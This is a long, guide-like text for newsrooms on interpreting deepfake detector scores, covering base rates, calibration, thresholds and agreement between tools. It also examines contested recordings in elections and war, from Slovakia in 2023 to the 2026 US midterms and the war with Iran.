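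Independent tests can also be unfair to a tool. Lin and colleagues counted cartoons, memes and ordinary Photoshop edits as fake, so a detector built to find AI-generated media could correctly classify some of these as not AI-generated and still be marked wrong. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy, based on a public academic collection, and was right about 29 of the 30 genuine and heavily altered images in NewsGuard's audit, but its tool did badly on political videos in 2025. An accuracy claim may hold for only one medium or one version of a tool.

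A newsroom can get more relevant figures by running its own test. It could take a few hundred of its photographers' pictures, send them through the messaging apps that witnesses use, and count how many the tool flags as fake. Running the tool on fakes that its fact-checkers have already exposed would give a rough idea of how many it misses, though the newsroom would need to keep adding new ones. Both the tool and the generators will change, so the newsroom should record the version and date with every result and repeat the test after a major update.

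Journalists also need to consider what happens to a file after they upload it. TrueMedia.org's terms warned that "Anything you share will not be private", and users' uploads became part of Deepfake-Eval-2024. If the candidate's audio came from a confidential source, uploading it could expose the source or give outsiders the recording before the newspaper decides whether to publish. The editor should read the tool's terms first, or use software that runs on the newsroom's own computers, even if it is less accurate.

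## Working out what a detector score means

During the war with Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to show that he was alive. Hive's detector rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users shared that result as proof that he had been killed. Blachez and colleagues report that comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed the video was genuine.

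Hive's score didn't mean there was a 96.9% chance that the video was fake, because training a detector doesn't ensure that 97 of every 100 files scoring 97% are fake. Statisticians call scores "calibrated" when they match the true proportions. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three detectors trained on face swaps and found that their scores differed most from the true proportions on the generators they handled worst. Biswas could correct any detector's scores using labelled examples from the same generator, but corrections learned from other material failed on unfamiliar generators. An editor with a new clip rarely has labelled examples from the generator that made it.

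Even a calibrated score is only right for files with the same share of fakes as the collection used to calibrate it. If a developer calibrated a tool on a collection that was half fake, a score of 97% is about 32 times as common among the fakes as among the genuine files. In a newsroom where one file in ten is fake, a file with the same score would have a 78% chance of being fake.

### The chance that a flagged file is fake

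To work out this chance, an editor needs the tool's sensitivity *s* (the share of fakes it flags), its false-positive rate *f* (the share of genuine files it flags) and the base rate *π* (the share of fakes among the files the newsroom checks).

Take 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and a tool with *s* = 90% and *f* = 13.3%. The tool flags 90 of the fakes and about 120 of the 900 genuine clips. Only 90 of the 210 flagged clips are fake, or 43%. In general, the share of all files that are both fake and flagged is *πs*, and the share that are genuine and flagged is (1 − *π*)*f*, so:

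chance that a flagged file is fake = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule. If half the clips are fake, the same tool flags 450 fakes and about 67 genuine clips, and the chance that a flagged clip is fake rises to 87%.

These inputs are only illustrative. The 13.3% is the combined false-positive rate from NewsGuard's audit, and the 90% detection rate is an assumption. If one clip in ten is fake, a false-positive rate of 40%, the highest in that audit, would lower the chance that a flagged clip is fake from 43% to 20%. A rate of 1% would raise that chance to 91%.

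A tool's overall accuracy can't replace these figures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector with a system combining several, using 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them synthetic. Both were right 94.7% of the time, but the single detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the genuine faces and the combined system 6.6%. If only 1% of pictures were fake, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the combined system's. The synthetic faces came from a 2019 generator, so these error rates may not apply to newer fakes.

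### Where the starting probability comes from

No newsroom knows its base rate exactly, and counts of published fact checks don't provide it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends repeating the calculation for a range of plausible base rates. With the illustrative tool, a flagged clip has a 26% chance of being fake if the base rate is 5%, and an 87% chance if the base rate is 50%.

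The range matters less to an editor who has already investigated the clip. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) notes that fakes may make up less than one in a million videos in a large collection, so most alarms from even an extremely accurate detector would be false. It contrasts this with forensic analysis, where experts have already selected the videos and use the score as one more piece of evidence. Newsroom work is closer to the forensic case. But clips that journalists select because they look odd are often blurred or heavily compressed, and blur and compression also make detectors flag genuine files. Selecting these clips may therefore raise the false-positive rate as well as the base rate.

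Source tracing changes the starting probability that a particular file is fake. Suppose the editor with the candidate's audio initially thinks there is a 30% chance it is fake. She then finds that the account that first posted it has also posted cloned voices of other politicians, and raises her estimate to 70%. If the illustrative tool now flags the clip, the chance that it is fake rises to 94%. If she had instead found a second person who was in the room and had also recorded the same words, she might have lowered her estimate to 2%. The same flag would then raise it only to 12%.

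The 70% and the 2% are judgements, and another editor might choose different numbers. They also have to be based on evidence other than the score. If a fact-checker called the account's earlier clips fake because the same tool had flagged them, the editor would be partly counting the tool's results twice.

### Files that pass, and files without signatures

A similar formula gives the chance that a file is genuine when the tool doesn't flag it:

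chance that a passed file is genuine = (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) + *π*(1 − *s*)]

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 13.3%, the two formulas give these results:

| Share of files that are fake | Chance that a flagged file is fake | Chance that a passed file is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 43% | 99% |
| 30% | 74% | 95% |
| 50% | 87% | 90% |
| 80% | 96% | 68% |

A genuine recording that passes the test thus becomes less credible as fakes become more common or as the tool misses more of them. If half the files tested are fake, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 50% reduces the chance that a passed file is genuine from 90% to 63%.

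*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses this calculation to measure the liar's dividend, which it defines as the chance that a recording is fake after it has passed a detector. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, that chance rises from 3% when one political recording in ten is synthetic to 12% when three in ten are. Raising the sensitivity to 90% reduces the 12% to 4%.

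The book then adds signed provenance records. Let *c* be the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature a forger can't imitate. The share of all recordings that are genuine and unsigned is then (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*), which replaces (1 − *π*) in the formula. Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake and 700 are genuine, and 630 of the genuine ones are signed. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% passes about 67 of the 70 unsigned genuine recordings and 30 of the fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is therefore genuine 69% of the time, compared with 96% if no recordings are signed.

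The book treats this loss of credibility as a useful incentive to sign. That is reasonable for a campaign, which can choose the equipment for its official videos, but it could be badly unfair to a witness with an ordinary phone. An editor should use the signing rate for the kind of source she has, counting only signatures that would have survived the route the file took. If hardly anyone filming a protest has a signing camera, *c* is close to zero and a missing signature is almost no evidence of whether the footage is real.

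The calculation also assumes that signatures can't be forged, but the AI image signed by a Nikon camera shows that they can. It describes what a viewer should conclude from the numbers, but the book acknowledges that most people may not update their beliefs this way.

### Thresholds

One company's thresholds can differ between media. Reality Defender's help page *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?* (Finn) classes a score of 60% as "suspicious" for audio but "AI-generated" for video and images. Scores from different tools are even harder to compare. Singh and colleagues found the threshold that best separated real from synthetic faces for each of five detector scores, and those thresholds ranged from 0.06 to 0.88, so a score of 0.5 would be a strong warning from one detector and fairly reassuring from another.

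Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the illustrative tool's sensitivity from 90% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 13.3% to 1%. If one file in ten is fake, a flagged file now has an 87% chance of being fake, up from 43%. The tool also misses 40 of every 100 fakes instead of ten, so a pass is weaker evidence that a file is genuine.

The right threshold depends on what the newsroom will do with the result. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends a sensitive setting for choosing what to inspect and much stronger evidence for a public accusation. It also recommends a band of scores in between for which the tool gives no verdict. A score of 60% could be a sensible reason for an editor to have a colleague look for the original file, but it isn't enough to justify printing that the clip is fake.

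### When several tools agree

If two tools each had the illustrative error rates and made their mistakes independently, 81% of fakes but only 1.8% of genuine files would trigger both. With one file in ten fake, a file that triggered both would have an 84% chance of being fake. If the tools always made the same mistakes, that chance would stay at 43%, however many such tools the newsroom ran.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested three openly available detectors on 2,000 images from an OpenAI generator and 2,000 old photographs from Flickr. Treating an image as fake if any detector flagged it caught 95.7% of the fakes but also misclassified 20.7% of the genuine photographs. Requiring at least two detectors to agree reduced those figures to 69.5% and 1.7%.

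That is an improvement, though a smaller one than independent tools would give. The detectors' individual false-positive rates were 16.8%, 5.5% and less than 0.1%. If their errors were independent, two or more would have flagged about 0.9% of the photographs, roughly half the rate Ali observed. Ali didn't test whether one detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well, and warns that the benefit may shrink if developers increasingly train on the same data.

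Tools that share a design can agree more often and fail together. Singh and colleagues combined five scores from only three detectors, since three of the scores came from versions of the same detector. Two of those versions gave different verdicts on 14% of the faces, compared with an average of 34% across all pairs of scores. All three versions also failed together on some unusual files. For a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, which meant "real", yet the combined system returned a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Requiring scores from at least two different designs would have prevented that verdict.

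Tools with different designs can still be wrong for the same reason. Three of the tools in NewsGuard's audit flagged most of the lightly edited news images, so their agreement on such an image is weak evidence of whether the event happened. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so a newsroom cannot check how independent the tools are. It is safer to treat several matching scores as somewhat stronger evidence than one score, and to look for a different kind of evidence. *TRIED*, a WITNESS paper by anlen and Wojciak, describes a case in which detection tools gave conflicting results on an image. Analysts concluded that the image was authentic after tracing related accounts and looking for similar images.

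### The dispute over percentages

Journalists at the June 2026 workshop at New York University complained that being told an image is rated 70% not AI-generated doesn't help them. Schellmann and colleagues write that reporters are more comfortable with a yes or no, and that audiences want one too. They add that reporters often can't explain the percentage because the tools don't show how they reached it.

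anlen and Wojciak agree that fact-checkers struggle with confidence scores, but they consider a bare yes or no inadequate as well. They want tools to identify the suspicious part of a file, describe the kinds of manipulation they can detect and warn users when a file is unlike their training material. A forced answer also hides information. With a threshold of 50%, scores of 51% and 99% both become "AI-generated", and a file too poor to analyse still gets a verdict.

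The reporters are right that an unexplained 70% is of little use, and readers would probably take a printed score as the chance that the picture is real. But a yes or no from the same tool would be just as unexplained. Tools would help more if they reported "flagged", "not flagged" or "no reliable result", along with their error rates on similar files. The newsroom can keep the number in its own records and tell readers what the other evidence supports.

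### Recording a score in the verification file

1. Identify the file by its hash. Note where it came from, whether it is an original or a copy from a platform, and any cropping or conversion before the test.
2. Before running the tool, write down a range for the chance that the file is fake, with the reasons for it. This makes it harder to adjust the estimate to suit the score.
3. Record the tool, its version and settings, the date and time, the exact score, the label and the threshold. Include failed runs.
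4. State what the tool is meant to detect, and its sensitivity and false-positive rate on similar files. If nobody has measured them, say so and try a range of values.
5. Calculate the resulting range. Count tools that may share a model or training data as one source of evidence.
6. Write a one-sentence conclusion about authenticity, separate from any conclusion about the caption, and note what evidence would change it.

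For the candidate's audio, the editor might start with a 10% to 50% chance that the clip is fake. She might also assume that the tool flags 90% of fake clips and between 5% and 40% of real ones. If the tool flags this clip, the chance that it is fake rises to between 20% and 95%. Her entry could read, "The tool flagged this clip as synthetic, but its error rates on this kind of audio are unknown. Find the original before describing the clip as fake."

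## Contested recordings in elections and the use of outside analysts

If the editor can't find the original of the candidate's audio, she has few other ways to check it, because a voice recording has no visible scene whose location she could identify. anlen and Wojciak single out fabricated calls as a case where reverse searches and similar methods don't help, which often leaves fact-checkers dependent on detection tools.

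Leaked audio is also hard for those tools to analyze. People send it through messaging apps, which compress it, or play it on one phone and record it on another. In 2025, analysts examined a supposed WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, planned to disrupt the country's elections. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that the analysts received only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. Overlapping voices can also hide signs that audio was AI-generated.

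Even if analysts could reliably establish that a call contains no synthetic speech, it could still be the work of an impressionist or a splice of real sentences. Politicians' voices are easy to clone because so much of their speech is online, and Hany Farid has said that one minute of someone's voice can be enough (GIJN). Analysts can also use those online recordings as genuine samples to compare with a leak.

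### What to send and what analysts test

The editor should send the earliest copy she has, without trimming it or removing noise, and explain how it reached her. Analysts also need to know the language and dialect, when the conversation supposedly took place and who supposedly took part. She should include recordings known to contain the candidate's voice, with phone or radio interviews among them if possible, since a speech in a hall sounds different from a call for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

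Newsrooms also have to decide what to ask outside analysts. In one leaked call, Dorote Yurashvili, a senior Georgian cleric, appeared to withdraw his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked analysts whether AI had generated the audio and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. A detector that looks for traces of AI can't identify the speaker.

To test whether a leaked clip contains a particular person's voice, analysts compare it with genuine recordings of that person. Software converts short stretches of speech into lists of numbers that describe the voice, and recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. The analyst then measures the distance between the lists. A small distance supports the claim that the person is speaking, while a large one may indicate a clone or an impressionist, although noise can also increase the distance. The method can miss a spliced recording, because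 the person may really have said every word in it.

To check a leaked recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made its own AI clone of his voice and compared it with the leak. Human listeners can also provide evidence. Wojciak and anlen report that a native Spanish-speaking linguist used speech rhythms and grammar to help confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic.

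A fact-checking agency may give an opinion within hours, while tests by several teams can take weeks. With four days until the vote, the editor should send the file to outside analysts on the first day, while reporters are still looking for its source, and ask for a short preliminary answer. GIJN advises newsrooms to compile a list of suitable experts in advance.

### Slovakia, September 2023

On Thursday 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to spread online. It combined two still photographs with voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. They appeared to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* reconstructs the day:

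| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone created the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook, where it found its largest audience |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sent Tódová a link, and she contacted her editors |
| 15:58 | Denník N posted a short statement calling the video a hoax |
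| 16:41 | Police warned of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
| 21:51 | AFP published a longer analysis |

Denník N needed less than 40 minutes to determine that the recording was fake because Tódová, one of the supposed speakers, worked there and knew the conversation had never happened. But readers who already distrusted her had little reason to believe her newspaper's denial.

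AFP's analysis, which didn't depend on Tódová's word, came almost ten hours after Harabin's post. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) reports that AFP cautioned that no tool could detect AI content with absolute certainty, but said the recording contained several anomalies and the voices were not natural. The interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats also judged it artificial, partly because of the speakers' unnatural tempo, and investigated who had circulated it. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that Tódová herself noticed unfinished sentences and strange pauses before her replies.

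Slovak law prohibits campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote. According to The Dial, this prevented the media and the government from publishing specific statements about the fake, and the police warning named nobody. Denník N and AFP both published that day, so the rule can't have silenced everyone, but it made the fake harder to debunk widely. Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* quotes a report that Meta's policy on manipulated media covered altered video but not audio. Meta began blocking posts late that evening, and AFP labelled others as false, but copies stayed online.

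Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won almost 23% of the vote, against just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. Some journalists concluded that the fake had changed the result. GIJN wrote that it "helped swing the election", and The Dial's subtitle made a similar claim, although its article says the effect cannot be gauged definitively.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give good reasons for doubt. Much of the speculation began because Šimečka had led in the exit polls. They argue that the polls probably understated Fico's support because his more distrustful voters were unwilling to answer. A recording from two days earlier also can't explain why the count differed from the exit polls, because pollsters question people who have already voted.

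De Nadal and Jančárik also describe an electorate that was already receptive to Fico's message. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, over half believed disinformation about election manipulation, and support for Ukraine was weakening. Fico could therefore have won without the fake, but it may still have had an effect. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake mobilised disenchanted voters, though the paper calls its analysis speculative.

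The recording seems unlikely to have decided the election. About three million people voted, and Smer led by roughly 150,000 votes. To produce that lead by moving people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the fake would have had to change about 75,000 votes. AFP's fact-checker estimated that over 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Even with an unknown audience on Telegram and email, it would have had to persuade an extraordinary share of the people it reached.

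De Nadal and Jančárik describe the reverse of the liar's dividend, in which politicians can share a fake and claim to believe it is real. Marček wrote that he had "no doubt" about the recording. When The Dial later asked Harabin why he had shared it, he said he didn't remember. In January 2024, prosecutors declined to investigate.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

AFP already had a fact-checker in Slovakia, where it checks posts for Meta. A newsroom without that kind of help can apply to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. The Force connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with specialists in media forensics. By early 2024 it had 15 teams with about 40 experts from research and industry. Some specialised in images, video or audio, and others knew the local context.

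Newsrooms apply to the Force through a form. It can't take every case, so it looks for those with a high impact. WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* gives as examples recordings that could contribute to violence or affect democracy or human rights. anlen, who manages the project, told GIJN that it mostly works with local journalists and fact-checkers who have limited access to detection tools, and is less likely to help a newspaper like The Guardian, which has its own investigators. WITNESS passes on as much of the analysis as it can, and journalists decide how to use it. Experts can also decline a file, as some did when the quality was too low in a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine.

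In the pilot phase, the experts analysed dozens of clips and chose six high-impact cases for closer study. Four of the six were audio, which surprised the researchers. This is better evidence of where newsrooms need help than of how common audio is among political fakes. Six is a very small sample, and journalists may send the Force more audio because they can settle more of the videos themselves.

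### Tamil Nadu, April 2023

One of the Force's early cases concerned Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the state leader of the rival Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), released a noisy 26-second recording. In it, a voice like Thiaga Rajan's accused members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiaga Rajan called it fabricated and warned people never to trust audio "without an attributable source".

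On 25 April, Annamalai released a clearer, 56-second recording in which the voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan responded the next day, blaming a "blackmail gang" for fabricated clips (The South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023)).

Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes what happened when its journalists sent both recordings to the Force. Three teams tested them independently:

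| Analysts | 26-second clip | 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a company that makes generation and detection software | Inconclusive. The voice sounded as though it might be AI-generated, but there was too much noise | Authentic. Its experts found no traces of voice-swapping, and its detector gave 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | The opening matched his voice. The match then weakened, possibly because of noise | Matched his voice throughout |
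| Reality Defender, a detection company | Very likely fake. Several words were missing, as if voice-conversion software had failed to reproduce them | Likely authentic, with natural filler words, changes of emotion and native pronunciation |

The agreement on the 56-second clip is fairly strong evidence because the teams used different methods. The Naples researchers compared the voice with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiaga Rajan's speeches, while the two companies combined detectors with expert listening. DeepMedia also argued that it would be extremely difficult for any text-to-speech system to produce English with this southern Indian accent so faithfully. That argument is weaker now because it was based on the generators of 2023, and an analyst today would need to test current ones before repeating it.

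Counting how many teams reached each verdict doesn't help an editor judge the 26-second clip, because the teams all analyzed the same damaged audio and disagreed about what had damaged it. Reality Defender took the missing words as a sign of voice conversion, but noise or compression might also remove words. An editor could ask the teams to degrade one of Thiaga Rajan's genuine speeches to the same level and run their tests on it. If the genuine speech also lost words or matched his voice less closely, the evidence against the clip would be much weaker. Without that test or a cleaner copy, the clip's authenticity remains unresolved.

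Rest of World published each team's finding on each clip, which let readers see that his denials might be false about one recording and true about the other. The publication suggested that this could be India's first high-profile case of the liar's dividend. That reasonably describes his response to the longer clip if the three teams were right, though their finding does not address the alleged $3.6 billion. The results came too late for the immediate dispute, appearing more than a month after the second recording, when he was no longer finance minister.

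Annamalai also faced a contested recording in the same dispute, when DMK supporters circulated audio they called the "BJP Files". He said someone had assembled it from a podcast interview. According to Swarajya's *BJP Files shared by DMK supporters is cut copy paste fabricated audio*, he shared a video that played the audio and the interview one after the other. Listeners could check his explanation, which made it much more useful to a reporter than a bare denial.

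### Genuine videos that people called fake

Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell ill in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and stayed out of the country for months, while his government released little information about his health. It then published a video of his New Year address. His face looked stiff and his delivery odd, and some opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and said the address had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern. Loyal forces put down the attempted coup within hours.

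Analysts who later examined President Bongo's video address found no evidence that it was synthetic, and the effects of a stroke could explain his appearance. But their findings came well after the coup attempt, and authenticating the video could not have shown whether he was fit to govern. Access to Bongo or independent medical information would have given reporters better evidence of his fitness. The soldiers' argument didn't depend on the video being fake, since a genuine video of an obviously ill president could raise the same doubts.

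A case in Ghana was much easier. A vice-presidential candidate claimed that a video of him making controversial promises was a deepfake. anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, points out that the video showed a large crowd from several camera angles, with a sign-language interpreter. The Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic. Reporters could also have looked for people who had been in the crowd, whose accounts would have been harder for the candidate to dismiss than a forensic report.

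Detectors can make a false denial seem scientifically supported. anlen and Wojciak report that online tools wrongly flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. A detector also wrongly flagged audio of Ghana's president before a general election, but human experts caught the mistake. In Georgia, analysts examined a video presented as evidence in legal proceedings against protesters. A tool flagged it as AI because of blurring and a red circle around an important area, which the experts explained were ordinary edits.

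### Ireland, October 2025

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the state broadcaster. A synthetic newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the favourite, had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. A synthetic version of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's vote was off and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would become president automatically. Culloty (2025), in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, reports that an analyst at EDMO Ireland found its details notably more sophisticated than those of other examples he had seen.

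Despite its quality, the video was far easier to check than a leaked call because it described a public event. Connolly could confirm whether she had withdrawn, and RTÉ whether it had broadcast the bulletin. She called the video malicious and said she was "absolutely still a candidate" (Carey, 2025, *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race*). The claim about cancelling the vote also conflicted with recent events. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, but his name stayed on the ballot paper and the election went ahead.

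The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares. Meta removed the account on Wednesday after the Irish Independent contacted the company, which left time for corrections to reach people before they voted. Connolly had almost twice Humphreys' support in a poll the previous week and won by a landslide. Turnout was 45.8%, slightly higher than in the previous presidential election (International IDEA), so there is no obvious sign the fake kept many voters at home.

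### The United States, 2024 and 2026

A 2024 robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, has a tool that recognises audio made with its products. Researchers who used it found a very high likelihood that the voice was made with those products. NBC News then traced the audio to a magician, who said a consultant for a rival Democratic campaign had paid him to make it. He said making it took less than 20 minutes and cost one dollar. His account confirmed the tool's result, according to GIJN, and gave reporters some information about the motive, which no test of the file could have provided.

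A recording from the 2026 midterms is harder to classify. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, made no public appearances from 30 September to 9 October, and his office said he had the flu. On 11 October, the commentator Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call on X. In it, a man asks about Talarico, and a woman who says she is at the Lindner Center of Hope, a mental health facility in Ohio, replies that it looks as though he "was just discharged this evening".

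Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) published a transcript of the recording with the responses to it. The centre said the same day that it had never treated Talarico. Talarico wrote that he had never been to Ohio, and his campaign said he had been recovering at home in Austin. In *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't*, Saul (2026) began a discussion of the audio by asking whether this was the AI election deception people had been waiting for.

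The woman's voice could have been generated by AI, or she could have been an actor or a real employee who made a mistake. In the transcript, she seems to suggest that she can't find him in her records because of the discharge. A test for synthetic speech could not distinguish an actor from a mistaken employee.

The centre's statement is the strongest evidence here, because the centre holds the records and has less to gain than the campaign. A reporter could also ask Sortor for the full recording and the phone log, since the clip starts partway through the conversation. The date of the call also matters. The woman mentions a discharge "this evening", Sortor's post puts it "earlier this week", and Talarico appeared at a music festival in Austin on 9 October.

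Later that month, the Associated Press investigated two videos about Democratic Senate candidates. One, in the form of a newscast, used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, who had once worked as an intern for Sherrod Brown of Ohio, to support an allegation against him. The other showed a supposed former student of Talarico speaking to the camera. The AP's report, published as MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026), combined several kinds of evidence:

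- Akbik said that every claim the newscast attributed to her was "completely made up".
- Farid's analyses indicated that AI had probably generated or manipulated both videos. He called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake".
- Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the videos had previously shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris in 2024.

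Akbik's statement is the most direct evidence that the allegation was false, because even if a video is a low-tech fake, the story it tells can be true. Linvill's finding supports a link with Russia but doesn't prove who made the videos, since accounts can share material that others made. The AP therefore described the videos as "likely" from Russia. X removed the original posts, but copies were still circulating on 27 October, a week before election day.

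Campaigns also used synthetic media openly. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’ Alarms blare as Republicans unleash tsunami of deepfaked attack* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements up to 11 October, at a cost of $137 million. One, from Talarico's opponent Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated Talarico delivering remarks based on things he had really said, with some of the wording altered and some of the context left out (Walker, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, 2026). If an unlabelled excerpt reached a newsroom, a detector could correctly identify it as synthetic, but a reporter would still have to compare each sentence with Talarico's original remarks.

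### Unequal access to tools and expertise

Reporters in the United States can often call a specialist such as Farid, and the recordings they check are usually in English. Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, uses "detection equity gap" to mean the lack of suitable tools and skills among the people who most need them.

Some detection tools work poorly in certain languages. In Cambodia, some couldn't analyse the Khmer in a leaked recording that supposedly captured a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Wojciak and anlen report similar trouble with Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects. The Force's experts sometimes didn't know the local language, so they had to rely on their tools' results and couldn't spot possible errors. In Sudan, detectors gave inconclusive results for a walkie-talkie conversation because radio transmissions sounded unlike the audio they were trained on.

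Other failures depend on who appears in the recording. Dark skin and heavy compression together made a video of a Ghanaian politician harder to analyse. Popular training datasets consist largely of white faces, anlen and Wojciak note. In Venezuela, analysts could not use voice comparison for a local journalist because they had too few public recordings, whereas hours of a president's speeches would have been easy to find.

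Cost and technical skill can also limit which tools newsrooms use. Some tools charge for each check, and some raise their prices once many people depend on them. One fact-checker couldn't use a voice-recognition tool because it required knowing the programming language Python. Free tools can be worse than none. When Mexican journalists tested a real photograph and a deepfake with several public detectors, the results conflicted, and one tool labelled the real photograph as manipulated. The images concerned a claim that President López Obrador had posed with the drug trafficker El Chapo. The Force's experts, who had better tools, concluded with high confidence that the suspect image was manipulated.

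WITNESS, which campaigns on this issue, selected these cases, so they show how detection fails but not how often. Chandra and colleagues measured a fairly modest gap for languages other than English, but an average across languages can hide much worse results for those with little training data. It also leaves out newsrooms that can't get a tool or an expert.

Local services can help newsrooms check some contested recordings. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts suspicious recordings from the public through WhatsApp (World Economic Forum (2024)). The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM used a detector from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on a supposed call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. According to The News Minute's *Viral phone call between Swati Maliwal and Dhruv Rathee is a deepfake*, the fact-checkers first listened closely and heard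 a jump nine seconds in, where Maliwal's voice overlapped with itself. The detector then supported their suspicion. Ordinary editing could also have caused the overlap, so the two checks together were more informative than either alone.

### Judging tools by field use

anlen and Wojciak's TRIED benchmark, whose name stands for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection", turns these problems into a checklist for judging detection tools. They based it on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers it had helped. It covers six areas:

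1. **Real conditions:** Can the tool handle compressed files, background noise, overlapping voices and unfamiliar kinds of media?
2. **Explanation:** Do its developers state what it can detect and where it is unreliable, and does it identify the suspicious part of a file?
3. **Access:** Can the intended users afford it, understand it and run it on a poor internet connection without exposing sensitive files?
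4. **Fairness:** Have its developers tested it across languages, accents and skin tones?
5. **Durability:** Do they update it, tell users about changes and withdraw it when they stop maintaining it?
6. **Fit with other checks:** Does its output help a journalist who is also tracing the source and interviewing witnesses?

A small newsroom could ask a vendor these questions before paying for a subscription, and a failure to answer would be informative. Precise information about how a detector works helps a journalist interpret its results, but it may also help a forger avoid detection. anlen and Wojciak therefore recommend that developers describe their tools' training and purpose in general terms without publishing the exact patterns the tools detect.

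TRIED is a checklist rather than a set of test recordings, so it doesn't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a compressed phone call in the candidate's language. If nobody has measured that, an analyst who speaks the language and can ask for a better copy may be more useful to the editor than another score from a detection tool.

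## Contested footage in war

Reporters can usually check a leaked campaign call by phoning the people supposedly speaking, but the people in war footage may be dead, offline or afraid to talk. Dozens of other clips may also need checking the same day. Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, reports that AFP published more than 500 debunks in the first month of the 2026 war with Iran, between a fifth and a quarter of them about material that used AI. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

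Official sources were not reliable either. In the first days of the war, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria published a synthetic picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. President Trump wrote that buildings and ships "shown to be on fire are not", and blamed AI. Many such pictures were fake, but his blanket denial also covered genuine ones.

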